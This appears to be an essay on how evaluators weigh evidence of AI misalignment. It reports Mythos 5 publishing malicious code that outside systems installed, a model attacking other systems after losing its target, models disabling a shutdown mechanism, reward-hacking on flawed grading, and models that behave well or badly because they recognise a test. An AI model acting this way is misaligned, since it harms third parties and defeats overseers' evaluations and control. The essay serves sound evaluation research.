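The worst incident involved Mythos 5, which was responsible for most of the misconduct in UK AISI's 122 runs. It published malicious code in a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic replayed the run from the point where Mythos 5 committed to this plan, adding evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which Mythos 5 said that its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it still went ahead in about 45 per cent of replays, as often as before. If the attack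 had depended on Mythos 5 believing it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made the attack less common.

A more charitable reading is possible, because a model can acknowledge that something might be real and still give it a very low probability. When Anthropic added a line stating that the host was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the code by the original route, although in 22 per cent of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. It seems to have been willing to attack a target that might be real, but not one it had been told was real.

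Mythos 5 also read the evidence selectively. Separate copies of the model, shown the outputs from the incident one at a time, judged 79 per cent of them to be signs of a real system, but during the incident the model clearly drew that conclusion after about 1 per cent of its actions. It admitted possible harm in 13 per cent of answers to an ordinary follow-up question, and in 27 per cent when told that the operators wouldn't read the answer. Anthropic also found hints of unspoken doubt in the model's internal activity, but considers them weak evidence because its tools for reading that activity can produce false explanations.

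Anthropic names two causes: *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies its actions, and *recklessness*, in which it keeps trying to solve the task even when this could do harm. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 had goals beyond the assigned task or was aware of misleading anyone.

The situation contributed too. An unreleased research model started attacking other systems after its own target shut down. In replays where Anthropic let the model give up without a penalty, it always gave up within four turns of losing the target. In another incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 repeatedly tried to abandon an impossible task, but the command for abandoning it didn't work.

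Anthropic could not trace the biased reasoning to a single cause in training. However, Mythos 5's training had left out some early exercises that reward a model for accepting failure, an omission Anthropic now considers a mistake. A version trained with more such exercises averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point bias scale, compared with 4.1 for the released model. This is better evidence than comparing different models would be, because both versions came from the same partly trained model. But Anthropic was investigating its own products and relied heavily on other AI models to grade the results. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, has agreed to conduct its own investigation.

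### The critics

Some scientists think that research on AI misconduct too often skips this work. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield and colleagues, 2025) compares studies of AI scheming with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. It finds, according to *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026), that researchers in both fields relied on anecdotes, attributed too many human traits to their subjects, and described behaviour in terms of mental states without good reason.

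Gupta and colleagues add that many experiments lack controls for simpler explanations. In one study, models disabled a shutdown mechanism even when told to allow the shutdown, which looked like self-preservation. In a follow-up, investigators found that much of this behaviour came from unclear instructions and the incentive to finish the task. The behaviour disappeared when they made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority.

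Their own experiments show how high an innocent baseline can be. They studied *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples makes it behave badly in general. When they instead trained a small model on unpopular opinions about art and design, 5.9 per cent of its coherent answers still counted as misaligned. A similar rate after training on harmful examples would therefore be weak evidence that the harmful content was responsible. The measured rate also depended on the grading method, ranging from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent for the same set of answers. The small model's baseline may not apply to larger models, but researchers could easily measure a baseline for each one.

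Gupta and colleagues distinguish three kinds of evidence so that researchers claim only what their evidence supports. Behavioural evidence shows how often a model does something in a given setting. Functional evidence shows that the behaviour has harmful effects in realistic use. Causal evidence shows why the behaviour happens, and requires experiments that test other explanations. Words such as "deception" usually suggest a cause, even when the experiment has measured only behaviour.

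Some object that waiting for causal evidence could be disastrous, as when governments delayed action on tobacco and fossil fuels because industry kept asking for more proof. Gupta and colleagues reply that behavioural evidence can already justify monitoring and further investigation, but that researchers shouldn't describe uncertain findings as settled. This fits the earlier decision rule, which lets an evaluator act on a small probability of severe harm. Others object that exploratory studies can't meet such standards. Gupta and colleagues accept this, provided the studies are labelled as exploratory.

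Innocent explanations need the same scrutiny. "The model was confused about something" fits almost any result, so it predicts very little, and an investigator can usually find an edit that seems to confirm it. The look-elsewhere effect applies here too. If each edit has a 10 per cent chance of stopping deliberate misbehaviour, perhaps by distracting the model, at least one of 20 edits will probably stop it. An investigator who reports only that edit will wrongly attribute the misbehaviour to confusion. To avoid this, she should state in advance what the model is supposed to be confused about and which edit should remove the confusion.

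### When a model recognises a test

A clean alignment assessment should reassure an evaluator only to the extent that the assessment would have caught a misaligned model. As with the team of experts described earlier, a clean result is weak evidence if d, the probability of finding trouble in a misaligned model, is close to the probability of finding it in an acceptable one. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* applies the same principle to single experiments, advising investigators to change their minds very little when a predicted sign of misalignment fails to appear, unless they have strong reason to think the experiment would have revealed it.

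Recognising a test can reduce d without anyone noticing. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* points out that alignment evaluations have to determine whether a model will misbehave, whereas capability tests measure what it can do. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test will pass. Suppose an assessment would catch 90 per cent of misaligned models that don't recognise it and none of those that do, and also flags 5 per cent of acceptable models:

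| Share of misaligned models that recognise the test | Chance of catching a misaligned model | Clean result favours "acceptable" by | Bad result favours "misaligned" by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 9.5 to 1 | 18 to 1 |
| Half | 45% | 1.7 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| Nine in ten | 9% | 1.04 to 1 | 1.8 to 1 |

Test-awareness can also make acceptable models look worse. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* cites a study of Google's Gemini models, which sometimes realised that a test was looking for a particular bad action and deliberately took it. If 30 per cent of acceptable models fail for reasons like this, and half of the misaligned ones recognise the test, a bad result favours misalignment by only 1.5 to 1.

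Anthropic faced this problem when it recreated the break-ins in a simulation. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs, and two newer models did so in 31 and 33 per cent. But in every harmful run, the model correctly thought the situation was fake in some way. The results suggest that the newer models are safer than Mythos 5, but it is hard to say how often any of them would do the same to a real company.

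Researchers often check whether a model mentions being tested. Aditya and Gerson distinguish *evaluation awareness*, in which a model works out what a test measures and adjusts its behaviour, from *simulation awareness*, in which it only notices that the setting is artificial. In the funding-email case, Kimi K2.5 behaved almost identically whether or not it mentioned a test, so they think it had only simulation awareness. Checking for such mentions can detect only awareness that a model puts in writing, and Anthropic warns on its Alignment Science blog that selecting transcripts with no mention of a test is far from enough to rule out subtler awareness.

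An assessment can also have a low d because nobody tested the right situation. Anthropic's checks before release gave no warning of misalignment as severe as Mythos 5's. They had never included a hacking exercise with no permitted solution and mixed signs about whether the internet was real, so the clean result was very weak evidence that this particular fault was absent.

### Putting numbers on the explanations

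An evaluator still needs prior odds on misalignment. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* says that a reasonable observer will have "skeptical priors", but doesn't give a figure. It lists ten cases of suspicious behaviour that turned out to have benign explanations. These cases were chosen to show that such explanations are common, so they can't be used to estimate a base rate. If they had been a random sample, we could be 95 per cent confident that at most 26 per cent of such cases are misalignment.

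The share also depends on what counts as misalignment. In one of the ten cases, an earlier Claude model, Mythos Preview, took overly aggressive actions because of an excessive drive to finish its tasks. Anthropic now cites similar behaviour by the same model as an example of recklessness, which it classes as misalignment. Conversely, Mythos 5's attack may not meet the essay's definition, since Anthropic found no clear evidence that the model knew its targets were real. Two evaluators who agree on the facts of these incidents could still give very different priors.

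Likelihoods are easier to measure, because researchers can build a model with a known fault and see how often a test reveals it. Anthropic did this with a simplified copy of the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to exploit flawed grading attacked in 38 per cent of runs (uncertainty range roughly 26 to 52 per cent). If the runs are independent, a model with that fault would complete ten runs without attacking less than 1 per cent of the time. Ten runs without an attack would therefore favour a model that never attacks over one with the fault by about 120 to 1, or by 20 to 1 if the faulty model's attack rate is at the lower end of the range.

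None of the eight ordinary Claude models that Anthropic tested attacked the simulated company, even though one of them, Mythos 5, had already broken into a real company. The 120 to 1 figure therefore applies only to the fault that Anthropic built into its modified model.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* proposes a more direct way to measure likelihoods. Researchers would create two models that take the same harmful action, one deliberately and one by mistake, and ask an investigator to tell them apart. The paper describes a rough trial in which a model has to repay a friend by sending money to the friend's email address. One model has a secret instruction to use an address that differs by a single letter. For the other, the researchers replace the friend's address with that wrong one everywhere it appears, so the model makes the same payment innocently. If investigators accused 80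 per cent of the guilty models and 5 per cent of the innocent ones across many such pairs, an accusation would multiply the odds on misalignment by 16, at least for models like those in the experiment.
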